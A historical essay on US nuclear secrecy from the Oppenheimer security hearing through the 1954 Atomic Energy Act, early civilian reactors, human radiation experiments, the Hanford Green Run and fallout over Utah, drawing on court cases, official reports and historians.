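The Joint Committee had dismissed William Borden over the hydrogen bomb document that Wheeler lost. On 7 November 1953 Borden wrote to Hoover that "more probably than not" Oppenheimer was a Soviet agent. He based this on Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, his inconsistent statements to security officers and his advice against the hydrogen bomb. Borden offered no new evidence of spying.

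Hoover passed the letter on, and on 3 December Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information. He noted in his diary that earlier reviews had found no evidence of disloyalty but that Oppenheimer might still be a security risk. His administration also feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was accusing the government of sheltering Communists, would take up the case first.

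Another reason for a new review was legal. In April 1953, Eisenhower had replaced Truman's loyalty programme with an order requiring that a person's employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security." Wulf points out that this put more of the burden on employees to clear themselves.

On 21 December Strauss, now chairman of the AEC, and Kenneth Nichols, its general manager, showed Oppenheimer the charges. He could avoid a hearing by resigning as a consultant, and his contract was due to expire in six months anyway. He refused to resign because that would have implied he agreed that he was unfit to serve.

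Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned the 1930s and early 1940s. He had given money to left-wing causes through the Communist Party, and his wife, his brother and a former girlfriend had all been members. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb even after Truman decided to develop it, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

The most damaging charge against Oppenheimer involved his friend Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature at Berkeley. In early 1943 Chevalier told him that an acquaintance could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer rejected the idea but did not report it for months. When he did, he gave security officers the acquaintance's name but withheld Chevalier's, and he invented a story about approaches to three other people. Groves eventually got Chevalier's name from Oppenheimer and kept Oppenheimer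 in his job. Oppenheimer was still seeing Chevalier socially in December 1953.

### The hearing and the wiretaps

J. Robert Oppenheimer's security hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954, and its transcript fills 993 pages, according to Linder (2020), in *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)*. Gordon Gray, president of the University of North Carolina, chaired the board. The other members were Thomas Morgan, a businessman, and Ward Evans, a chemist.

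The AEC's rules required boards to avoid "the attitude of a prosecutor" and to make clear that they were holding an inquiry, not a trial. But the AEC hired Roger Robb, an experienced trial lawyer, who cross-examined Oppenheimer and his witnesses as if he were prosecuting them. Before the hearing, the board spent a week reading FBI files with Robb and refused to let Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, join them. The rules allowed the board to see the files and have assistance, but barred any assistant from giving it an opinion on the merits of the case. Because the board and Robb met in private, it was hard for outsiders to know whether Robb had followed this rule.

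Garrison had no clearance and had to leave when classified subjects came up. Security officers had secretly recorded their interviews with Oppenheimer in 1943, and Robb had transcripts that Oppenheimer had never seen. When Robb asked why he had made up the story about Chevalier, Oppenheimer replied, "Because I was an idiot."

Meanwhile, the FBI was listening to the defence prepare its case through a tap it had kept on Oppenheimer's home telephone in Princeton since 1 January. An agent asked whether the tap should continue, since it might pick up conversations between Oppenheimer and his lawyers, and headquarters told him to carry on. The FBI sent summaries of what it learned, including the lawyers' plans, to Strauss, who would later vote on the case.

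### The votes and the annulment

Time's *The Atom* reported that Evans, the chemist on the board, wanted to clear Oppenheimer, while Morgan, a businessman, and Gray, a university president, did not. All three considered him loyal. Gray and Morgan thought he had shown a serious disregard for security rules and found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. Evans objected that the AEC had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 with most of the same information.

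Nichols also recommended against clearance. On 28 June, two days before Oppenheimer's contract expired, the Atomic Energy Commission voted 4 to 1 to deny it (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). The majority based its decision on his character and associations, and called disloyalty only one possible ground for disqualification. It said it had given no weight to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954).

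Every commissioner except Strauss wrote a separate statement, and two of them rejected the majority's reasoning. Murray (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, agreed with the result but considered loyalty the main issue. He defined loyalty to include obedience to the security system, and by that definition found Oppenheimer disloyal. Henry Smyth, the only commissioner to vote for clearance, found no sign in the record that Oppenheimer had ever revealed a secret.

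On 16 December 2022, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) 1954 decision on the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) cites "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations." In her order, Granholm also concluded that AEC leaders had been more interested in discrediting Oppenheimer in debates over nuclear policy than in protecting secrets.

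### Was it security or politics?

The AEC had good reason to investigate people, because spies had passed through the wartime checks. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had been a Communist as a student in Germany, so it made some sense to ask about political associations. But this was a very crude way to find spies, because many Americans had supported left-wing causes during the Depression and the Spanish Civil War, and very few of them spied. The number of clearances the AEC denied does not measure how many leaks it prevented, because nobody knows what the people it turned away would have done.

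There was also a reasonable case against Oppenheimer. He had lied to security officers about being approached on behalf of a foreign power, and a junior employee who did the same might well have lost a clearance. Groves, who had insisted on keeping Oppenheimer during the war, testified that he would not clear him under the standards of 1954.

But Oppenheimer's lie was already known. He had told the FBI in 1946 that parts of his story were false, and Strauss had voted to clear him in 1947. According to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, the journalists Joseph and Stewart Alsop argued that Strauss had known essentially the same facts both times, and the AEC answered by quoting the hearing board and Nichols. The majority opinion, as extracted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, had already pointed out that no previous board had weighed the evidence on the basis of sworn testimony.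 The lack of sworn testimony was a fair reason to hold a hearing, but it did not justify tapping the defence's telephone calls.

The timing also makes it hard to believe that the AEC was mainly protecting secrets. It could have stopped consulting Oppenheimer and let his contract run out, but it issued a formal denial, which destroyed his influence inside the government. Wulf, who worked as an AEC security officer, treats the case as a dispute over military policy in which the loser was removed. The evidence supports her, although Oppenheimer's dishonesty gave his opponents much of what they needed.

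### Effects on careers and research

Some scientists clearly lost jobs because of their politics. The physicist David Bohm refused to answer questions from the House Un-American Activities Committee, and Princeton did not renew his appointment, although a court acquitted him of contempt. He moved to Brazil. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist, had to leave the University of Minnesota in 1949 and spent most of the next decade ranching in Colorado. In both cases the pressure came from Congress and the universities, not from an AEC clearance board. Oppenheimer himself kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

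The historian David Kaiser shows in *The Atomic Secret in Red Hands?* (2005) that theoretical physicists attracted particular suspicion. Many people imagined the secret of the bomb as a piece of theory that one person could carry away. Yet Kaiser's work on the training of physicists also shows that by the early 1950s American universities were awarding roughly three times as many physics doctorates a year as before the war.

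The AEC had no obvious exodus of staff either. Its scientific and engineering staff, including contractors' employees, grew by about 5 percent to 14,269 in the six months to September 1954, which included most of Oppenheimer's hearing and the decision against him. The contractors had 689 vacancies. But some able scientists refused to advise the AEC because it demanded full clearance even in subjects such as general genetics, where they did not need to see secrets. The loss of a few important advisers could easily go unnoticed in totals for the whole workforce.

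The effect on what scientists were willing to say is harder to measure. Walter Gellhorn's *Security, Loyalty, and Science* (1950, reissued 2019) draws on two years of research and many interviews to examine whether fear of being smeared was keeping scientists out of public service. Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) uses FBI files and scientists' papers to trace a change in scientists' politics. They campaigned openly against the May-Johnson bill in 1945, but by the end of the decade their leaders increasingly preferred to negotiate quietly with officials, including over loyalty cases.

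Wang argues that anticommunism narrowed political debate among scientists. Her individual cases are strong evidence that some people had reason to be afraid. How much fear narrowed debate overall is less certain, because the campaign for international control had also failed and many physicists now relied on military money. Scientists also continued to protest. Hundreds at Los Alamos signed a statement supporting Oppenheimer, and in July 1954 the Federation of American Scientists sent Strauss proposals for protecting the rights of people under investigation.

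## Costs to research and industry, and the opening of 1954–1955

An engineer with a clearance could work on reactors in the government's programme, but no company could legally build its own nuclear power station until 1954.

### Why no company built a reactor

The 1946 Act kept reactor fuel under government control, ruled out licences for reactors that made plutonium, and let the AEC force inventors to license their patents to competitors. A company's engineers would also have struggled to design a reactor, because the AEC generally showed Restricted Data only to people who needed it for defence work.

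Companies did gain experience, but as contractors running the government's plants. From 1951, according to Quist, the AEC also let some of them join study groups that could see secret data, and eighteen groups existed by the end of 1954. These groups gave companies a way to study reactors but not to sell them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes hearings in 1953 at which company spokesmen told the Joint Committee that industry could make progress only if the government eased its restrictions on information.

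Military priorities, as well as the law, stood in the way of civilian nuclear power. According to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), the United States put nearly all its atomic resources into weapons between 1946 and 1952, and uranium was too scarce for civilian power reactors. Even in 1954, reactors for ships and aircraft took up most of the AEC's reactor budget, staff and laboratory space. A company free to buy uranium in 1948 would have had to compete with the bomb programme for it. In its first years, the monopoly therefore probably held industry back less than the list of prohibitions suggests.

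### What secrecy orders cost inventors

The best measurement of how secrecy affects inventors comes from outside the nuclear programme. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a wartime law that let the Patent Office withhold patents and order applicants to keep their inventions secret. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

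Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross instead used the fact that an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others of the same technical class and year, and checked the result against some 13,000 patents that officials had examined for secrecy but decided not to keep secret. He measured follow-on work by whether later patents cited the invention.

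Among inventors and companies without government research contracts, patents kept secret longer were cited less. Relative to ordinary patents, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive at least one citation than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer. The patents that officials had let through showed no such pattern. The difference came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work without ending it.

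Gross also studied companies' patenting after the war. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less likely a patent owner was to patent in a field if all its wartime applications there had drawn secrecy orders than if almost none had. The figures take account of the owner's patenting in 1930–1934.

| Patent owners | 1946–1950 | 1951–1955 | 1956–1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 30 | 25 |
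| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | 67 | 65 | 40 |
| No government research contract | 40 | 38 | 26 |
| Government research contract | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Some of these companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks it more likely that they changed their research, because large companies are usually the quickest to replace patents with trade secrets, but here the small ones reacted most. The total loss to the economy is uncertain, since the most heavily affected fields grew quickly both before and after the war. The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret, since new technical terms from the secret patents spread through other patents and books only from 1945.

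The figures do not apply directly to nuclear work. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the cancellation of 1945 did not cover them. Half of those patents took nearly twelve years or longer to issue, and secrecy that long might have done more damage than he measured. However, most nuclear inventors worked for the government or its contractors, and he found no clear effect on contractors. The study is good evidence that secrecy can drive private companies out of a field, but the law had kept them out of the reactor business from the start.

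### What the 1954 Act changed

Congress opened the field because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build useful power stations first and win influence over countries that needed electricity. The United States itself was not short of energy. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race." That December, in his Atoms for Peace plan, Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations an international agency that would hold a pool of nuclear material for peaceful use. He could not share American technology abroad or bring in private companies at home unless Congress changed the 1946 Act.

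Republicans wanted companies to own reactors. Many Democrats objected that this would give away technology the public had paid for, an argument Congress had accepted in 1946. After one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history, Eisenhower signed the new law on 30 August 1954.

| Subject | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Effectively closed to private owners | Private companies could own and run them under licence |
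| Fissionable material | Government property | Still government property, but licensees could borrow it |
| Nuclear information | Secret unless the AEC declassified it | The same rule, but from 1955 companies could get permits to see data on civilian uses |
| Test for declassification | Publication would not harm national security | Publication would not pose an "undue risk" to it |
| Reactors for other countries | No help until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards | Help allowed, with safeguards against military use |

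The new declassification test mattered more than its wording suggests, because it let officials accept a small risk. The old test was very hard to pass, since almost any fact about reactors might help a foreign weapons programme a little. The Act also loosened the patent rules.

The Act loosened the government's monopoly on technical data but did not end it, although Walker and Wellock write that it did. Restricted Data was still secret from the moment it was created, and the AEC could close a subject it had opened. In the 1960s four companies had permits for private research on the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Quist records that the AEC asked them to stop, and they did.

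### Subsidies and insurance

Few companies rushed to use their new freedom. Nuclear electricity was certain to cost much more at first than electricity from coal or oil, and nobody had settled on the best type of reactor. Neither the AEC nor the industry shared Strauss's 1954 prediction of electricity "too cheap to meter."

In January 1955 the AEC therefore began the Power Demonstration Reactor Program. It offered to do research for companies in its own laboratories, contribute fixed sums to the companies' own research, and waive its charges for the use of government fuel for seven years. The companies would pay to build the plants and cover most of the running costs. By August five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build plants, two of them without government help.

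The AEC had to decide how much to help private companies build reactors. It was already building a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, where the government owned the reactor and a local utility supplied the site and the turbines. Holl and colleagues describe a "Shippingport dilemma" in which paying more towards a private project made it more of a government project, but paying less gave the AEC less say over which reactors companies built. Democrats on the Joint Committee thought the government should build more reactors itself. In 1956 they proposed a bill ordering the AEC to construct six large plants, but the House rejected the bill by twelve votes.

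Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, far more than any other American industry could get, but a serious accident might cost much more. General Electric told the Joint Committee in 1957 that it would stop work on the Dresden power station near Chicago unless the government provided insurance.

That September the Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover for each accident and limited the industry's liability to the combined total. Nobody could reliably estimate the damage an accident would cause, and Senator Anderson chose the figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check." The act guaranteed victims a source of compensation. It also moved much of the risk to taxpayers and, above the limit, to the victims themselves, unless Congress voted more money.

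### The first licensing dispute

The 1954 Act set up a two-step licensing process. A company first needed a construction permit, which the AEC could issue only if it found reasonable assurance that the plant could run safely at the proposed site. Once the plant was complete and met the safety requirements, the company could get a licence to load fuel and operate it. This let construction begin while engineers were still working on safety questions.

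In January 1956 a group led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor meant to make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's advisory committee of outside experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. In June, while the application was still under review, Strauss told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC granted a conditional permit in August by three votes to one.

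The majority could defend granting the permit because the permit did not allow the reactor to operate, the company had agreed to carry out tests, and waiting for the results might have delayed an important project. The AEC's treatment of the experts' report is harder to defend. It offered the Joint Committee a copy only if the committee kept it confidential, and it refused to give one to the governor of Michigan because the report was an internal document. Anderson responded by amending the insurance bill to make the experts' reports public and to require a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked the amendments but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

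### The Geneva conference of 1955

Atoms for Peace also led to a scientific conference. Isidor Rabi, who organised the American part, found little enthusiasm when he proposed it in 1954. He recalled in *International Cooperation in Science* (1956) that scientists in America and Europe expected a propaganda stunt that the Soviets would boycott, and thought secrecy would make the papers poor. But the Soviet Union voted for the conference, and when the American government invited papers, scientists quickly submitted more than 1,000.

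The conference opened in Geneva on 8 August 1955. The IAEA's *The Geneva Conference* counts 1,428 participants and 1,067 papers from 38 governments. The papers covered subjects from reactor design and uranium prospecting to medicine. About 60,000 people came to see a working American reactor. "Now everybody feels he can talk freely," Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, said in Time's *The Atomic Future*.

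The United States released large numbers of neutron cross sections, the kind of figure that Fermi had withheld for carbon in 1940. Time's *The Philosophers' Stone* reported that a Soviet delegate named Vavilov said the figures would help his country's peaceful work enormously. Soviet physicists had been running reactors since 1946, so they must already have measured the most important cross sections themselves, just as Bothe had measured carbon's in Heidelberg. But there are thousands, and each is difficult to measure, so American secrecy had probably slowed Soviet laboratories, though it had not stopped the Soviet Union from building reactors or bombs. Soviet secrecy presumably slowed American laboratories too.

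Western scientists also learned how large the Soviet programme was. Rabi judged it second only to the American one and thought its scientists were extremely capable. The Soviet scientists knew their Western colleagues' published work well, although most of them had never left the Soviet Union.

Openness also risked helping nuclear weapons spread. Power reactors make material for bombs, and Rabi expected other countries to work out for themselves how to build the bombs, so he wanted an international control agency before reactors spread. Quist writes that some of the information the United States declassified between 1955 and 1978 helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the worry about the spread of weapons. In 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy power to restrict some declassified information that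 it could not reclassify.

### Fusion research in 1958

Controlled fusion, the attempt to get steady power from the reaction behind the hydrogen bomb, stayed largely secret after 1955. Officials had some reason for caution, since neutrons from a working fusion reactor could turn uranium into plutonium. But in 1956 Kurchatov described Soviet fusion experiments in a lecture at Harwell, and in 1958 the American and British governments declassified their fusion research in time for a second Geneva conference.

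That conference was about twice the size of the first, with 2,692 participants and 2,135 papers, and fusion was on the agenda for the first time. It turned out that no country had a fusion reactor that produced useful power. The discussions helped dampen the hope, common in 1955, that cheap electricity from fission or fusion was close.

Fusion is therefore a clearer case against secrecy than the cross sections were. The governments had been hiding unfinished research from others who were stuck on the same problem. But they could not have known this beforehand, and a breakthrough in one country would have made its secrets much more valuable. The release also did not settle the legal position of private fusion research. By the late 1960s officials were again asking whether they could control a company's fusion results.

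### The first power reactors compared

An experimental American reactor in Idaho produced the first useful electricity from fission, a small amount, in December 1951. The Soviet Union connected a five-megawatt reactor at Obninsk to its grid in June 1954. Britain opened Calder Hall, a much larger station, in October 1956, and the United States followed with the 60-megawatt Shippingport station in December 1957.

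State ownership and secrecy under the 1946 Act cannot by themselves explain why the United States came third, because the Soviet and British governments also owned their reactors and kept much of their work secret. The three countries also wanted different things. Britain was already importing coal and needed another source of power, while the United States had plenty of fuel. Calder Hall also made plutonium for British bombs, which gave the government a second reason to build it.

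The AEC gave priority to reactors for submarines and other military vehicles, and tested a submarine reactor successfully in 1953. Shippingport began as a reactor for an aircraft carrier, a project that Eisenhower's administration cancelled to save money. The AEC removed the naval features and turned it into a power station. American civilian nuclear power came later partly because the AEC put military reactors first, but it started with a design that the military had paid to develop.

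The government also paid for much of the other early research. It built a reactor in Idaho to test how radiation affected fuel and building materials, and its laboratories ran experiments on several competing designs. In 1953 the National Security Council, which advised the president, expected the government to keep paying for long-term research even after companies could own reactors. Eisenhower doubted that industry would take part without large subsidies.

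By 1962 six sizeable power reactors were running, and companies had built two of them without subsidies. Walker and Wellock note that the fourteen reactors then operating or under construction were still far from competitive with coal and oil. The AEC admitted to President Kennedy that its 1950s programmes had left the nuclear industry with more capital than it could use.

The first four proposals under the demonstration programme all built on reactor types the AEC was already developing. If companies had been free to experiment from 1946, they might have found better ones, but they would have had to pay for years of research with little hope of an early return. Even in 1957, after the law had changed and subsidies were on offer, an American Management Association symposium concluded that for another decade the industry was unlikely to attract anyone looking for quick profits.

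## Radiation experiments and concealed fallout, 1945–1995

The 1946 Act required the AEC to protect people's health during research and production, but it also let the AEC decide what the public could learn about that work. Anyone the programme exposed to radiation therefore depended on officials to tell them. Officials often kept quiet, and some of their papers show they were worried about lawsuits and bad publicity rather than Soviet spies.

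### The plutonium injections

The first experiments grew out of a safety problem at Los Alamos, where workers were handling plutonium, a new element, and doctors could not measure how much of it got into the workers' bodies. The *ACHRE Report* (1995), by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, fourteen private citizens whom President Bill Clinton appointed to investigate, traces the work to August 1944. That month Oppenheimer authorised research on detecting plutonium in the lungs and in excreta, but he wanted any human experiments done somewhere other than Los Alamos. Nine days later the Manhattan Project's medical director, Stafford Warren, and other doctors agreed to use both animals and people.

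The doctors planned to inject people with a known amount of plutonium and measure how much they excreted. They could then estimate from a worker's excreta how much plutonium remained in the body. According to the Nuclear Museum, they injected eighteen people between April 1945 and July 1947, at hospitals in Rochester (New York), Oak Ridge, Chicago and San Francisco. They injected eleven others with uranium or polonium.

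All the subjects were hospital patients, and nobody expected the injections to help them. The Advisory Committee pieced together what the plutonium patients had heard, partly from interviews that the AEC conducted in 1974:

| Hospital | What the patients heard | Their risk of later cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Rochester | Apparently nothing about an experiment | Most had serious chronic illnesses, but a few lived more than twenty years |
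| Oak Ridge (one patient) | A doctor who said he gave the injection reported that nobody had obtained consent | Probably small, but the man was in his early fifties and apparently healthy |
| Chicago (three patients) | That the injection "was not necessarily for the benefit of the patients" but might help others | None, because all three were apparently dying |
| University of California | By a secondhand account, that the substance resembled others used to control growth; some may have heard nothing | Two lived long enough to be at risk |

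The committee could not tell whether the plutonium had harmed anyone. The uranium experiment at Rochester was more dangerous because the doctors were looking for the lowest dose that caused detectable damage. They reported finding it in their sixth patient.

Doctors outside the nuclear programme also experimented on patients without asking them. According to a 1946 letter about the California injections, this was normal practice in the hospital. But doctors generally asked healthy volunteers, and the polonium patients at Rochester are said to have volunteered after an explanation. Members of the public also wrote to the AEC offering to take part in radiation research, so the doctors could probably have found willing subjects.

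At least one researcher saw the ethical problem. Deseret News' *1950 Memo Said N-Experiments Were Nazi-Like* (1993) quotes a memo warning that a proposed experiment would have "a little of the Buchenwald touch." The memo passed between Joseph Hamilton, who had reported on one of the California injections, and Shields Warren, the AEC's head of biology and medicine.

### The memorandum of April 1947

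In December 1946 a senior Manhattan Project doctor recommended declassifying a report on two of the Chicago patients because he saw nothing in it that the secrecy rules protected. An AEC declassification officer overruled him the following February. The Advisory Committee found the officer's explanation in a file at Oak Ridge. He believed the report exposed the government to "a devastating lawsuit" unless someone had the right legal papers. The head of the AEC's medical division agreed with its public relations staff that releasing the report would be unwise.

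Colonel O. G. Haywood made this a general rule on 17 April 1947. Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) quotes his instruction to release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." Officials were to classify such documents as secret. That July, the heads of biology and health at the Argonne laboratory said that releasing the Chicago and California reports would not harm the national interest. The AEC still refused to release them because the patients had not received the plutonium as treatment.

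The AEC was also writing its first rules on consent. Its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required in letters of April and November 1947 that an experiment offer some hope of helping the patient. The April letter asked two doctors to certify that the patient understood and was willing, and the November letter asked for the patient's "informed consent in writing." The rules were demanding for the time, but few AEC researchers saw them. Officials also used them to decide which old experiments they could declassify. Seventeen of the eighteen plutonium injections came before the letters and met neither condition, so they stayed secret.

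The AEC similarly screened medical papers that involved no human experiments. Until at least April 1949, its public relations and insurance staff reviewed research reports before declassification. The Advisory Committee quotes the insurance branch's comment that one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees." Army rules of 1936, which the National Academies quote, had already allowed officials to classify information that could damage the "prestige" of a government activity. Truman limited classification to national security in 1951, but his order did not change older statutes.

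Secrecy was only partly to blame for what happened to these patients. The government sponsored nearly 4,000 human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers that were unlikely to injure an adult, though some studies exposed children to a risk of thyroid cancer that doctors would now consider unacceptable. The AEC classified very little of this research after about 1950. Doctors who published openly also neglected to ask patients for consent, so ending secrecy would not have made them ask.

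After the experiments, secrecy further harmed the plutonium patients and their families by keeping them from learning what had happened or going to court. When the AEC traced survivors in 1973, it hid the purpose of the tests from them. It falsely told relatives of dead patients that it was following up on past medical treatment. The full plutonium report, on which the industry had based its safety procedures, was not available to the public until 1971.

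### The Green Run at Hanford

After the Soviet test of August 1949, the US Air Force wanted to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. Plutonium plants give off radioactive gases that aircraft might be able to detect. But on test flights near Hanford, instruments could not pick up the plant's gases more than two miles away, because the plant now filtered its exhaust. The Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which ran the site, therefore agreed to make the exhaust more radioactive for one night.

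On 3 December 1949, workers at Hanford dissolved used reactor fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, which is why it was called "green". They also switched off the scrubbers that usually caught about 90 percent of the radioactive iodine. Workers normally let fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. Much of the danger comes from iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so about a quarter remains after 16 days and less than one part in two thousand after 90.

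The stack released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131, according to the Advisory Committee. (A curie measures how fast a material gives off radiation.) GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), by Congress's auditors, puts the total radioactivity at almost 28,000 curies. The planners had wanted a steady wind to carry the gas away and dilute it before it reached the ground, but the wind failed and the cloud stayed over the area for several days. Some plants contained 400 times the concentration then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Contamination spread from Kettle Falls in northern Washington to Klamath Falls in southern Oregon, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*.

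Aircraft detected the gas more than 100 miles away, but the experiment seems to have had little military value. The Air Force's classified histories omit it. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repeat. He did not know that people absorb most of the iodine by drinking milk from cows that graze on contaminated grass, which scientists discovered shortly afterwards.

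The Green Run is famous because it was deliberate, but it was a small part of what Hanford released. In the rush to make plutonium between 1944 and 1947, the plant released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131, about eighty times as much as the Green Run. The neighbours were not told about those releases either. In 1946 a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, visited farms with two security agents who introduced him as "Dr. George Herd" of the Department of Agriculture. He held a radiation detector to the animals' throats when the farmers weren't looking.

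Some of the secrecy at Hanford had a military reason. In 1954, for example, managers considered warning people about contaminated fish in the Columbia River. They worried about the public reaction, and they also worried that contamination figures would let a foreign government calculate how much plutonium the plant made. Hanford could have warned people not to eat the fish without giving any figures, but it did not do so for many years. The Air Force could also have kept the purpose of the Green Run secret and still told people downwind that the plant was about to release something harmful.

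### Fallout over Utah

Between 1951 and 1962 the AEC exploded more than 100 bombs above ground in Nevada. Residents could see the flashes, so the AEC could not hide the tests, but it could control information about fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts down from the cloud.

The worst day for St. George, Utah, a town of about 4,500 people, was 19 May 1953. A bomb called Harry, about twice as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, went off at around five in the morning, and the wind shifted towards the town. According to *Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs* (Good, 2016), Frank Butrico, the AEC's monitor there, got dangerously high radiation readings at about nine. He telephoned the test site, got no clear instructions and went to see the mayor. The fallout cloud passed overhead while they talked.

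By noon Butrico had showered and changed his clothes on advice from the test site. He later regretted not passing that advice on. The AEC did not ask residents to stay indoors until that afternoon, after the heaviest fallout had come down. Butrico's instructions were to tell people that radioactivity was "a little above normal" and not harmful. Three days later AEC commissioner Eugene Zuckert told a meeting that the agency had "a serious psychological problem" and that one more incident might end testing in the United States.

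The AEC also avoided some measurements. A federal trial judge later found that it had decided not to test milk for fear of alarming the public. Arthur Wolff of the US Public Health Service wrote in 1962 that iodine levels in any milk from around Cedar City, Utah, in May 1953 would have matched those after the 1957 fire at Britain's Windscale reactor, when authorities destroyed milk from nearby farms. Nobody had tested the Utah milk, and officials had assumed there was no hazard.

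### The dead sheep

That spring ranchers had 11,710 sheep grazing north and east of the test site. They lost 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs. At least two of the first veterinarians to investigate thought that radiation had contributed to the deaths. In January 1954, however, the AEC announced that it had not, and the owners sued.

Judge A. Sherman Christensen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah heard the test case, *Bulloch v. United States*, in 1956. He found that the AEC had given the herders no warning and had not tried to find out where the sheep were, and he wrote that the government could be liable for failing to warn them. But the expert witnesses overwhelmingly said that fallout had not killed the sheep, so the owners lost.

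Congressional hearings in 1979 uncovered signs that the government had hidden evidence, and the owners went back to the same judge. Christensen (1982) ruled in *Bulloch v. United States* that government representatives had committed fraud on his court. Part of the dispute was over the word "now" in one of the government's answers. When the owners' lawyers asked in the 1950s whether anyone in the investigation had disagreed with its conclusions, the government replied that it knew of nobody who "now disagrees." Christensen also found that some AEC representatives had wanted their later research to discourage lawsuits, or help the government win them, because they thought the tests were vital to the country.

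An appeals court reversed him, with two judges dissenting. Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, wrote for the majority that the owners had seen the veterinarians' reports before the first trial and knew that some of the veterinarians had changed their minds. Experiments at Hanford had shown that radioactive iodine damages a ewe's thyroid before it affects her lambs, and the Utah ewes had normal thyroids. The majority accepted that cold weather, poor food and disease had killed the animals.

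The sheep cases are therefore weak evidence that the AEC concealed proof of what fallout did, but better evidence that it failed to warn people. Christensen's 1956 findings on the failure to warn still stood after the appeal.

### Castle Bravo and the film manufacturers

The AEC tested its largest bombs in the Pacific. One of them, Castle Bravo, exploded at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, on 1 March 1954, with about two and a half times the energy its designers expected. National Geographic (2022) described it as a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Powdery fallout fell on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, about 100 miles away, and the Navy evacuated the residents about two days later.

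On 11 March the AEC announced that some islanders had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity," that nobody had burns and that all were well. Many had already been sick, and burns and hair loss soon followed. Three days after the announcement, a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, reached port with all 23 crew members suffering from radiation sickness. One died that September. Because the boat was foreign, the AEC could no longer control what the world heard about the test.

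The AEC did give one American industry, photographic film manufacturing, advance warning of fallout. Fallout leaves spots on film, and in January 1951 radioactive snow from the first Nevada tests fell on Rochester, where Kodak made its film. After the manufacturers complained, the AEC agreed to tell them when and where to expect fallout so that they could protect their materials. It gave dairy farmers no such forecasts. If the AEC could safely share this information with film companies, national security was not a good reason to withhold it from parents whose children drank the milk.

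### The uranium miners

The clearest loss of life was among uranium miners. Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that builds up in unventilated mines. Doctors had known before the war that miners at Jáchymov died of lung cancer at high rates. The Advisory Committee found that at least several hundred American uranium miners had died of lung cancer caused by radon, and that the government had been studying the men as they worked.

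Ventilation would have reduced the danger, but the government did not require it or adequately warn the miners. Specialists knew of the danger, so secrecy about weapons explains little of this failure. The government was the only lawful buyer of the ore, so it could have insisted on safer mines, but it had a reason not to because it wanted a great deal of ore quickly.

### Estimating the harm from fallout

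Individual stories are a poor guide to how many people fallout harmed. One well-known story is that of *The Conqueror*, a John Wayne film shot near St. George in 1954. Of the 220 people in the cast and crew, 91 (41 percent) later developed cancer, but Good points out that between 38 and 44 percent of people get cancer at some point anyway.

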